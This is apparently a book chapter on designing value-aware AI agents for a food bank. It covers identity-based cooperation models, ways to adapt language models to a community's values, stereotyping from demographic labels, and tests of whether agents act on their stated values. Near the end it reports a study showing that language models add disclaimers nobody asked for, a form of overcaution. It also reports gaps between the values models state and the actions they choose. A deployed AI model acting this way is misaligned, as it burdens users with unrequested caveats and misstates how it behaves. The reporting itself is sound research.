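A selfish agent does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Now suppose the agent puts a weight of w on the other's payoff, where w = γ^d. Leaving out the shared divisor, 1 + w, its utilities are:

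- Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 6 + 6w and defecting gives 10. Cooperating is better if w is above 2/3.
- Against a defector, cooperating gives 10w and defecting gives 1 + w. Cooperating is better if w is above 1/9.

An agent therefore needs to identify much less with a defector than with a cooperator in order to cooperate. An agent with a weight of 0.5 that could predict the other's move would defect against a cooperator (for a weighted payoff of 10 rather than 9) and cooperate with a defector (for 5 rather than 1.5). A designer is unlikely to want an agent that exploits cooperators and gives way to defectors.

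An agent that cannot predict the other's move behaves more sensibly. Deshmukh and Srinivasa assume that it treats both moves as equally likely. Cooperating then has the higher expected utility when w is above 1/3, even in a single encounter with no threat of later retaliation.

In the 2026 simulation, 25 agents in a random network each played 100 rounds against every other agent. They updated their distances until the values settled, then played another 100 rounds. Deshmukh and colleagues repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

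| Elasticity | Games with mutual cooperation | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05 to 0.35) | 22% | 18,031 |
| Medium (0.35 to 0.65) | 64% | 26,125 |
| High (0.65 to 0.95) | 83% | 27,803 |

A gain was to be expected, since raising elasticity directly increases how much an agent counts others' payoffs. The more useful finding is that most of the gain came between low and medium elasticity. At a distance of 1, the weight equals the elasticity, so the threshold of 1/3 falls near the boundary between those two ranges, which may explain the jump.

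Cooperation spread the rewards fairly evenly in the random network. But in two other kinds of network, one with tight clusters and one with a few highly connected hubs, a few agents did very well and many did very badly.

### Agents that take advantage

Deshmukh and colleagues say their model can mitigate exploitation, and suggest it could help defend computer networks because attackers cannot game it. Their experiments did not test this. They compared their agents with agents that moved at random and with agents that played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In each run, all 25 agents used the same strategy, so no group of selfish agents met a group of cooperative ones.

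Deshmukh and colleagues also compared the identity-based agents with a weak version of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat agents that meet only one another cooperate in every round, whereas the identity-based agents reached mutual cooperation only about 60% of the time. But to introduce some variation, the researchers made the tit-for-tat agents move at random 10% of the time. One accidental defection then provokes another, and the agents ended up cooperating about as often as those that always moved at random. A more forgiving form of tit-for-tat would have been a better test.

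An agent whose identity includes others can be exploited and still have high utility. An agent with a weight of 0.8 that cooperates with a constant defector receives nothing, but its utility is 8 / 1.8 = 4.4 a round because it shares in the defector's gain. If it defected too, its utility would be only 1. Deshmukh and Srinivasa point out that such an agent "feels" gratified by the other's success. If a food bank's neighbour took every spare slot and returned none, the food bank's agent could have high utility while families in its own districts went hungry. The food bank should therefore monitor the meals its own districts receive separately from the agent's utility.

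The agent's defence is to increase its distance from bad partners. It updates its distance to each neighbour b as follows:

Δd(b) = e^r(b) / Σ e^|r| − e^c(b) / Σ e^|c|

new d(b) = old d(b) − λ Δd(b)

Here r(b) is the part of the agent's utility that comes from dealing with b, c(b) is the cost of dealing with b, the sums cover all neighbours, and λ sets the speed of learning. Deshmukh and colleagues ignore costs in their simulation because these are negligible.

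The rule can move an agent away from an exploiter when it has better partners, but it fails when all its partners are exploiters. If one neighbour cooperates and gives the agent a utility of 6 a round, while another exploits it and gives it 4.4, then with equal costs the exploiter's Δd is about 0.17 − 0.50 = −0.33, and the agent moves away from it. If both neighbours exploit the agent equally, their shares are 0.50 each, Δd is zero, and the agent never moves away from either. If the designer drops the cost term, Δd is always positive and the agent moves closer to both.

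The 2022 paper did test exploiters, in a different task where a network of 100 agents passed messages for one another. An agent gained 10 units when its own message was delivered, and lost about 1 unit, with nothing in return, when it passed on another agent's message. Deshmukh and Srinivasa replaced 20% of the agents with selfish ones and gave them the best-connected positions. The network still passed on messages about as often as before, and the other agents placed the selfish ones further away.

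The selfish agents still received higher real payoffs than the cooperative ones, because others carried their messages and they carried none. Greater distance did little to reduce those payoffs. The cooperative agents' only reason to keep helping was the utility they gained by identifying with others. Deshmukh and Srinivasa acknowledge that nothing discouraged the exploitation, although payoffs fell for everyone as the proportion of selfish agents rose. At the base cost, a weight of just 0.05 on the sender made passing on a message worthwhile, so the network might be less resilient if that cost were higher.

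For a food bank, this evidence supports having the agent identify with neighbours that have shown they will return help, and limiting how many slots it may give away. A contract or a regional authority would still have to deal with a neighbour that takes help without returning it.

### Distance to strangers

Earlier versions of the model covered only neighbours, meaning agents with a direct link. The 2026 version also estimates the distance to an agent that can be reached through others, much as a supplier might trust a new firm because a regular partner recommends it. It takes the path with the fewest links and combines the distances along it:

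d = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1 / (α n))

where x₁ to xₙ are the distances of the n links and α is a scaling constant. If α is 1, this is the geometric mean of the distances.

A mean doesn't have to grow with the length of the path. If every link has a distance of 2 and α is 1, an agent ten links away is at distance 2, the same as a direct neighbour. A stranger can also be closer than the neighbour who provides the connection. Suppose the van's agent places an unreliable food bank at distance 4, and that food bank places one of its own partners at distance 1. The agent's distance to the partner is then √(4 × 1) = 2. With an elasticity of 0.8, the partner gets a weight of 0.64 and the food bank only 0.41, even though the agent's only information about the partner comes from that unreliable food bank. If any link on the path has a distance of 0, the product is 0 and the stranger counts as much as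 the agent itself.

Adding the distances would avoid all three results. The partner would be at distance 5, with a weight of 0.33, and each further link would reduce the weight. Deshmukh and colleagues plan to try other ways of choosing the path, such as taking the most reliable one, but a mean would still not account for the path's length.

If an agent has no path to another, it sets the distance to infinity, so the other agent's weight is zero for any elasticity below 1. It then treats the other agent as a selfish agent would. This may be reasonable caution towards unknown software, but it would be a serious mistake with people. A district without a pantry might have no link to the food bank's network, and the agent would then give its families no weight, however great their need. If those families are entitled to consideration, the designer should set their distance directly instead of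 deriving it from the network.

### Identification without fairness

Caring about someone's payoff is also different from wanting to share fairly with them. Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the model on the ultimatum game (*Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, 2024). In this game, an allocator proposes how to divide a resource, and a recipient accepts or rejects the offer. If the recipient rejects it, both get nothing. In experiments with people, the most common offer is about half the resource, and recipients reject about half of offers of 20% or less.

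If the allocator keeps a share x, its utility is

(x + w(1 − x)) / (1 + w)

An allocator that gives the recipient's payoff a weight of 0.5 keeps everything, because this gives it a utility of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for an equal split. The same happens at any weight below 1, because the allocator still values its own units more than the recipient's. A recipient that also uses a weight of 0.5 accepts an offer of nothing, because the allocator's gain gives it a utility of 0.33. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that identity can make unequal allocation worse, since a recipient finds an unfair offer more acceptable the more it identifies with the allocator.

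They therefore added a fairness threshold, a share below which an agent perceives an allocation as a loss, and made losses count for more than equal gains. The agent judges the other player's share by the same threshold. With the threshold at one half, a recipient accepted only offers of at least half, however close it felt to the allocator. An allocator at distance 0 split the resource equally, and one further away kept more. Identification made the allocator generous only when the threshold was in place.

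Part of the problem comes from the game, where each unit is worth the same to both players, whereas food is worth more to a hungry district than to a well-stocked one. An agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on its neighbour will give away a meal if the meal would do more than twice as much good there. But when both districts are equally hungry, the agent has no reason to share equally, so the designer needs a minimum share or another rule that protects the worst-served.

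An agent whose identity includes others can still act unfairly. Deshmukh and Srinivasa describe a game in which three players get 6 points each if they all act responsibly, but two can collude to get 10 each and leave the third with 2. If only one colluder went back to acting responsibly, it would get 6, its former partner 1 and the third player 6. A colluder that identifies with its partner therefore has even more reason to continue, which fits March and Olsen's warning about narrow loyalties. But a colluder that counted all three players equally would also continue, because the three would get 22 points in total if it did and 13 if it alone stopped.

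Deshmukh and Srinivasa still call the responsible outcome better because they judge outcomes by multiplying the payoffs, which penalises inequality (6 × 6 × 6 = 216, versus 10 × 10 × 2 = 200). Their agents add the payoffs instead. When the agents treat every combination of the others' moves as equally likely, greater elasticity favours responsible play, but it gives them no reason to abandon collusion that has already formed.

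### What an identity adds to a weight

At any one moment, an identity is just a set of weights on other people's welfare. A designer could directly give the neighbouring food bank a weight of 0.8 and get the same decision as from an elasticity of 0.8 and a distance of 1. An elasticity of 0.5 and a distance of 0.32 would also produce a weight of 0.8, so nobody could use an agent's choices to work out its elasticity and distances separately.

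The model adds a way to produce the weights and change them. One number makes the agent more or less outward-looking, experience adjusts its distance to each partner, and the network supplies an estimate for agents it has never met. The list of what the agent identifies with can also stay the same from one task to the next while the schema changes. These are advantages in a system where agents come and go and no designer could set every weight by hand. For one van with three neighbouring food banks, a table of fixed weights would be easier to inspect and correct.

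Computational Transcendence also leaves out much of what identity means for people. Akerlof and Kranton's categories come with prescriptions, and March's questions lead to rules of conduct. An agent that only averages payoffs does not represent such rules, so a designer who wants the agent to act in keeping with its identity has to add them as constraints.

Updating distances from experience also weakens the distinction between identity and rational association. If the agent moves away from whoever brings it less utility, its attachment again depends on what it gets out of the relationship. That is a sensible way to treat a neighbouring food bank that never returns a favour, but not a district that brings the agent no utility because the van has stopped delivering food there. The food bank should fix the agent's distance to the families it has a duty to serve, and let experience change only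 its distance to partners that can choose how they behave.

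## Making a language model follow a community's values

The food bank has now made the main decisions about its agent's values and identity, and a short program could apply them to a table of numbers. But much of what a dispatcher knows arrives as text, such as a pantry manager's message that the freezer has failed or a volunteer's note about a family who stopped coming. A language model can read these messages and propose a response. It has no setting for the weight on need, though, so the builder has to give it the community's values in some other way.

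### Five ways to adapt a model

Three methods change only the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The builder can describe the community ("We serve nine districts, two of them without a pantry"), give examples of past decisions, or state target values ("Put need well ahead of short drives"). The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Where the prompt leaves something out, the model relies on patterns from its general training.

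Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The builder collects cases along with the answers the community would want, then trains the model further to make those answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a version that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

The builder can also let the language model propose several actions and have a separate value model score each one. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action.

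| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the community | A page of text | The model guesses whatever the page omits |
| Giving examples | A few past decisions, or a few dozen | Longer prompts; the model may copy mistakes in the examples |
| Stating target values | An agreed list of values | Phrases such as "well ahead of" have no fixed size |
| Fine-tuning | Often thousands of labelled cases | New training whenever the values change |
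| Separate value model | Labelled cases for training that model | Several proposals and a check for every decision |

Fine-tuning has another drawback for a value-aware agent, because the finished model has no separate weight for need that the community could inspect or change.

### Recognising what a community values

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods by having models distinguish high-scoring comments from low-scoring ones. The 75,000 comments came from 15 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where members vote comments up or down. The communities cover gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half of the comments had scores in the top 5% for their community, and the other half had low scores.

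The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Model and method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comment only | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, three labelled examples | 0.60 |
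| GPT-4o, Schwartz's list of basic values | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, community description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), fine-tuned, comment only | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, with the same context as above | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model trained on all communities | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, a separate model for each community | 0.74 |

Goyal and colleagues trained ModernBERT on the comments together with measurements such as politeness and sentiment. ModernBERT is an encoder, a small model that turns text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing a reply. It did better than every prompted model, including GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that never scored above 0.57.

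With plain prompting, the language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. Asking them to reason first or to consider Schwartz's values reduced the misses by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that the model often rejected short or obvious comments as low-effort, penalised harmless swearing, and dismissed in-jokes in gaming communities as irrelevant. It also accepted comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of an expert community's standard of evidence.

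A food bank could run into the same problem. One pantry manager might write "freezer's dead, send tins", while another sends three polite paragraphs about a smaller shortage. An agent that treats effort in writing as a sign of merit would favour the second manager.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that recognising what a community values requires training on that community's own data. Some of their evidence supports this. In a simpler model, supportive and polite language predicted approval in advice communities but not in gaming ones, and talking about oneself predicted approval in advice communities but disapproval in science ones. However, a single ModernBERT model trained on all the communities did almost as well as separate models for each (0.73 against 0.74), a gap smaller than the variation in results between communities (about 0.04). Although each separate model had only about a fifteenth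 of the data, most of the advantage over prompting came from training on Reddit votes in general, and training on one community's votes added little.

The comparison with prompting is also uneven because the prompted models output only yes or no, which leaves many pairs of comments tied. For example, a model that outputs yes for 30% of valued comments and 10% of the others ties on about two-thirds of pairs and gets an AUROC of 0.60. The same model might do better if it could score each comment out of 100.

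F1, calculated here from each model's yes-or-no answers, combines the share of valued comments a model finds with the share of its selections that are valued. ModernBERT scored 0.72 and the best prompt scored 0.48. Accepting every comment would score 0.67 on data split evenly between valued comments and the rest, so the low score for prompting mostly reflects how strict the prompted models were. A builder can often correct this strictness by asking the model for a numerical rating and lowering the cut-off.

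Prompting also used far less data, with at most three labelled examples per prompt compared with about 4,000 training comments per community. Current models can take far more than three examples, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the figure of 0.62 is weak evidence of what a good prompt can achieve now. Some of the gap may remain, because even a newer model can't account for a local joke or an unwritten rule that isn't in its training data or prompt.

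Upvotes are an imperfect measure of values. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that early or prominent comments collect more votes and that people are influenced by how others vote. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and the communities may want different things today. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out comments with middling scores and made valued comments as common as low-scoring ones. When the researchers counted only the top 1% of comments as valued, ModernBERT's score rose to 0.79, and when they counted the top 10%, it fell to 0.70. The methods ranked in the same order both times. The study also covered only 15 communities, while *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models match community preferences, covers 6,919.

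### Stating a target value in medical triage

Researchers have used medical triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first, to test whether language models can act on a value, which is harder than recognising one. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published 62 triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios, and the answers are labelled as high or low on one of six attributes. The attributes are following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, utilitarianism, and moral desert, which means favouring patients who have behaved well.

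In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave this case to a small model, Mistral 7B, in *ALIGN*, a software framework for comparing such methods. With an ordinary prompt, the model chose to treat the thief first because of the injuries. When told to put a high emphasis on "rewarding moral deservingness", it chose to treat the other person first, citing that person's moral merit.

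Hu and colleagues added a voting step to make such prompts more reliable. The model answers five times with a prompt for a high level of the attribute and five times with a prompt for a low level. When the target is high, each answer to the first prompt counts as +1 and each answer to the second as −1. Suppose the target is high moral desert and the model answers as follows.

| Patient treated first | High prompt | Low prompt | Score |
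|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Person who tried to stop the thief | 2 | 0 | +2 |

A simple majority of the answers under the high prompt would choose the thief. Subtracting the second set of answers removes the model's general tendency to treat the worst injury first and leaves the effect of the instruction. The drawback is that each decision requires ten answers.

Alignment accuracy is the percentage of cases in which a model picks the answer with the target label. A model that isn't told the target scores about 50%, because it gives the same answer whether the target is high or low. Llama 2 13B, the best model Hu and colleagues tested, scored 80% on high targets and 76% on low ones with a prompt alone. Voting raised these figures to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B, a weaker model, did not improve overall with either method.

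ALIGN repeated the test with newer models and no voting.

| Method | Average alignment accuracy |
|---|---|
| No target | 49% to 50% |
| Target stated in the prompt, four language models | 66% to 75% |
| Kaleido-L, a trained value model | 80.7% |
| Kaleido-XXL, a larger version | 82.6% |

Kaleido judges whether a value is relevant to an action and whether the action supports or opposes it. Its advantage varied by value. Both versions scored 100% on following protocol, which has only three scenarios, but 50% on fairness, no better than a model that ignored the target.

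These scores show that a sentence in a prompt can change what a model does, but a community needs an agent that can handle harder cases than the ones tested. Each test used one attribute at a time, and the scenario writers made the link between answers and labels obvious. The van's agent has to balance need against equal treatment in cases where neither answer has a label. The prompt also worked for a value that many doctors would refuse to apply, sending help to the less injured person, so a builder who lets users choose the target values needs to limit which ones they can choose. The tests did not measure whether medics would trust such an agent.

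### Checking proposals with a separate model

When the same model both proposes and judges an action, it can make the same mistake in both steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*. They aim to simulate how particular people behave.

They begin by asking GPT-4o to play an IT worker who scores 0.9 on self-direction and 0.6 on hedonism, and who feels groggy after a long day and a heavy dinner. The worker can go to the gym, eat a late meal, sleep, or go to a bar with friends. The model chose the gym in 93 of 100 trials. It treated the strongest value as though it settled every decision, while a real person with the same values would often go to bed.

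The Context-Value-Action architecture works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned language model reads the situation and the person's value scores, and proposes several actions.
2. A separate model, the verifier, scores how well each action fits those values in that situation.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

The verifier learned from records of what real people did in particular situations and from value scores that an automated tool inferred from their behaviour. The full dataset has 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues kept 10% of the users out of training for the tests below. The last column shows how much the spread of values among the simulated people differs from the spread among real people, so zero is ideal.

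| Method | Review ratings predicted | Places visited predicted | Spread of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, role play | 35% | 5% | +10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, most reasoning about values | 42% | 2% | −41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 43% | 23% | +19% |
| Full architecture with verifier | 47% | 32% | +1% |

Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason more about people's values made the simulated population less varied. Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement in accuracy, raising Qwen's accuracy on ratings from 22% to 43%, and the verifier added another 4 points. The verifier helped more with the spread of values, which was much too wide after fine-tuning alone. Selection stopped helping after about four rounds.

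This comparison prompts and trains different models, and GPT-4o-mini is old by late 2026. The bigger problem for a food bank is that the verifier predicts what people do, so an agent trained on the volunteers' delivery log would learn to propose short weekday trips, even if the volunteers think the distant districts should come first. The food bank would have to train its verifier on the community's judgements of proposed plans instead.

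It could also keep the same arrangement but replace the verifier with an explicit decision rule. The language model would read the morning's messages and draft five plans, and a program would score them on need and equal treatment, using the agreed weights. This keeps the weights visible. But the program can only pick from the plans it receives, so if all five neglect the district without a pantry, the chosen plan will too.

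### Demographic labels and stereotypes

None of these methods determines what the agent should know about the individuals it serves. Some builders include each person's social identity in the prompt as a label, such as an age group, ethnicity or income band. (This is separate from the agent's own identity, which concerns whose welfare it shares.) The label is easy to add and requires no data about what the person thinks.

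Giving the model a demographic label also adds little accuracy. ALIGN tested prompts such as "In terms of education level, you are College graduate/some postgrad" on American opinion polls. Across four models, the labels raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, far less than stating a value did in the triage test. For people earning at least $100,000, the label lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 70% to 56%.

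The label can also produce a stereotype. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' output resembled more.

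When asked what life is like for members of a group, the models often sounded more like outsiders imitating members than like members themselves. This happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. Responding about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

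The models also gave less varied answers than people did in almost every comparison. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, led to nonsense before the models' answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Internet text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone describing blind people from outside. Training also rewards the most probable continuation, which favours a group's typical answer over its unusual ones. They tested models from 2023 and expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same problems, but they make no claim about other kinds of training. Names helped in some cases. For example, a name common among Black Americans usually produced answers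 closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did.

However, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. The two findings are compatible, because a model can predict the average response of a large group and still misrepresent its members. That is a problem for a van agent, which deals with individual members. If its prompt contains the word "pensioner", it may plan deliveries as if nobody in the household could use an app or work a night shift.

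### Short profiles of a person's values

A value profile describes what one person cares about in a few lines of plain language. A profile for Ana, the volunteer driver, might read "wants the poorest districts served first; has to be home by five on weekdays". People can write their own profiles. When they have not, a language model can write one for them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one model reads some of a person's past ratings and lists the values that could explain them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, uses the list to predict how that person will rate something new.

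They compared profiles with other information about the same people. The figures are the percentage of new ratings that the model predicted correctly.

| Information about the person | Hate speech | Toxic chatbot conversations | US opinion polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 71.8 | 52.0 |
| All recorded demographics | 70.7 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| Value profile | 74.8 | 75.7 | 60.3 |
| Past ratings (up to 32, or 16 for toxicity) | 76.3 | 77.0 | 62.3 |

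For hate speech, a profile improved accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, while 18 demographic facts improved it by only 0.2. Demographics did as well as profiles on the opinion polls, mainly because they included political ideology and party, and the questions are often political. The raw ratings predicted best in all three tasks, but a person can't easily read 32 ratings and see what an agent will conclude from them. Profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in a form that the person described can correct.

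The researchers also grouped people by choosing a small set of profiles and assigning each person to the one that best explained their ratings. On the toxicity task, eight shared profiles predicted ratings slightly better than individual ones (76.9% against 75.7%). With four shared profiles, the groups had nearly the same mix of ages, races and genders. A food bank could use shared profiles to find clusters among its members without asking about ethnicity or religion, and it would hold less private information about each person.

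An inferred profile is still a guess, because several sets of values can explain the same ratings. People may also not want a machine to write down their beliefs at all. The quality of the model that writes the profiles matters too. When Sorensen and colleagues used two smaller models for this in the toxicity task, neither model's profiles improved predictions over having no information, and one model's made them worse. The food bank should show each person their profile before the agent uses it, so that Ana, for example, can replace "prefers short trips" with her actual reason.

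### When a protected trait should count

Protected traits are characteristics that discrimination law commonly covers, such as race, religion, sex or disability. Value profiles reduce the need to use these traits but don't eliminate it, and leaving a trait out can be as unfair as using it.

Suppose the agent finds that families from one ethnic group complain less about late deliveries, and starts giving those families the late slots. A family from that group then waits longer because of how other people behaved. Using ethnicity in this way is unfair because it doesn't change what the family needs, and the agent uses it only to predict something the food bank could have asked about. Sorensen and colleagues add that people do not choose many of their demographic traits, so it may be more justifiable to represent them by values they endorse on reflection.

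If every family has to collect its food from a pantry at the top of some steps, a wheelchair user gets nothing, even though the rule treats everyone the same. Ignoring the disability is unfair here because it directly affects whether the service works. The agent should still store the narrowest fact that solves the problem, such as "needs step-free access". Similarly, "eats only halal food" is more useful than "Muslim" because it comes from the family's own answer and doesn't depend on assumptions about other Muslim families.

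Deleting a trait from the agent's data doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since an address or a first language can stand in for it. The food bank can only find out whether treatment is equal by comparing results. If 30 of 100 families in one ethnic group get late deliveries and 10 of 100 in another do, somebody should investigate. The explanation may be harmless; perhaps more people in the first group work days and asked for evening deliveries. Without a record of ethnicity, nobody would notice the gap. Sorensen and colleagues also consider demographic data important for this kind of check. The food bank can keep the record away from the agent and have a separate member of staff compare the results.

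Training on a community's choices can also teach a model the community's biases. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) describes an experiment in which 748 people worked in groups and each group elected a leader for a survival exercise. Everyone also did the exercise alone, so the researchers could tell who would have led best. Earlier work had found that gender bias leads groups to pick worse leaders in this exercise. A model that learned to match such votes would look well aligned with the group while repeating its bias. Similarly, if dispatchers have long neglected pantries run by newcomers, an agent fine-tuned on their decisions would learn to do the same, so the builder should look for such patterns before training.

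Using identity in a prompt carries less risk when the aim is to widen a list of ideas. Wang and colleagues are most concerned about models that answer in place of a group when the answer depends on belonging to it. A food bank could ask a model what might go wrong with evening deliveries, then ask the families about the list. Even then, the prompt may not need demographic labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, other prompts, such as random personal descriptions that mentioned a pet or a favourite meal, produced at least as wide a range of ideas.

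### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how much the builder knows about the community's judgements and how much harm a mistake would do. At the food bank, a mistake in deciding which district goes without food could do far more harm than one in drafting a reply to a donor.

| Data available | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy only | Describe the community and state its values in the prompt | Let the model read messages and draft plans; an explicit rule ranks them and a person approves |
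| Dozens of past decisions with reasons | Add some as examples | Add some as examples, keep the rest for testing, and keep the explicit rule and the approval |
| Thousands of judgements from the community | Fine-tune a small model | Train a separate value model to check proposals, and have people review doubtful cases |
| Several judgements from each person | Infer value profiles that people can edit | Use a profile only after the person has confirmed it |

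A prompt is worth trying first because it takes an afternoon and provides a baseline for the other methods. Suppose the food bank has 60 past decisions that families and staff agree were good. It could put 20 in the prompt and test the agent on the other 40. If the agent matches 30 of them, its accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A fine-tuned model that matched 32 would not be clearly better, so the food bank would have no good reason to pay for it yet.

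What the agent got wrong in the 10 mismatches matters more than the average. If it picked the second-best delivery time in all 10, it needs a better prompt. If it ignored a short message about an empty pantry even once, the food bank should change the design so that every report of a shortage reaches a person, whatever score the model gives the report. Absolute prohibitions should be written in ordinary program code, because a prompt or fine-tuning only makes a forbidden choice less likely.

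## Testing whether the agent acts on its stated values

The agent now has a stated value system, made up of the weights, minimum levels and prohibitions that the food bank's members agreed on. If a program computes every decision from those weights, staff can check its arithmetic. But staff have to test what the agent does if a language model makes some of the decisions or supplies the scores, because the van can be sent somewhere the community's values don't support even when the model's description of those values is correct.

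### A procedure in five steps

1. Write predictions from the stated value system before running the agent, and decide how many misses would count as a failure.
2. Use cases the agent has never seen, and judgements from members whose answers played no part in building it.
3. Present each case in several wordings that mean the same thing.
4. Record what the agent does as well as what it says it would do, for example by letting it book deliveries in a copy of the scheduling system.
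5. Report the results separately for each subgroup of the community.

Written predictions stop staff from explaining away a bad result. The agent should send everything to the hungriest district if the weight on need is 0.6, and send equal loads if it is 0.4. Without a prediction, staff could attribute either choice to one of the community's values.

The cases must also put values in conflict, for example by making the hungriest district a distant one.

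Testing an agent on new members matters because it can learn the habits of particular people. Suppose a food bank's agent learned from 300 judgements by 30 members. If the food bank holds back a fifth of each person's judgements, it can test whether the agent predicts those 30 people. To test whether the agent can predict the rest of the community, the food bank has to hold back every judgement by some members.

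### Answers that change with the format

A questionnaire is the easiest test to run, but its results can depend on its format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model could therefore appear to switch from one country's views to another's because the options were in a different order.

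Leaving out a neutral option had an even clearer effect. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences with a four-point scale that forced a choice, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. But the midpoint may also have given the model a safe way to avoid choosing. The food bank's agent has to send each van somewhere, so its test should offer the choices it will have at work, including "ask the dispatcher" if that is allowed.

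Khan and colleagues recommend registering tests in advance and having people try to break the results. The food bank should also report the share of cases in which the agent decides correctly under all wordings. An agent that is right 90% of the time on each of eight wordings might get every wording wrong in the same tenth of cases and every wording right in the rest. If its errors were independent across wordings, it would get all eight right in only 43% of cases (0.9⁸).

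A model's answers about itself can be consistent and still predict its behaviour poorly. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual statistical standards, but the models' answers correlated on average only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. On responsiveness, the answers agreed much better with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). The food bank should therefore have people grade at least a sample of its agent's decisions.

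### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they choose. The study combined 56 of Schwartz's values with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion, to get 7,392 cases. In each case, a model stated whether it agreed with the value and, separately, chose between two described actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

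| Model | Endorsed the value but chose against it | Rejected the value but chose for it | Share of cases mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

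The two models have similar totals, but Claude Sonnet 4's errors were mostly failures to act on values it had endorsed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always erred by acting on values it had rejected. The researchers' main scores, about 0.18 to 0.56, look much worse than these percentages because they are F1 scores for the values a model rejects. Those values make up only 20% to 30% of cases, and random answers would score about 0.3.

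Some mismatches may come from how the values are defined. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly instead of giving them "unwavering support" every time. Many loyal people would do the same. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) objects that the prompts name the value and that multiple-choice answers reveal little about open conversation. Choosing a description of an action is also easier than carrying it out.

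*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having them act. The researchers built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task sets two values against each other without naming either, and an AI judge scored the whole series of actions. The 14 models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also gave four models the same items as both multiple-choice questions and tasks, and the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats.

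The software framework that connects a model to its tools also affected the model's priorities. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a basic framework to OpenClaw raised conformity from seventh to second.

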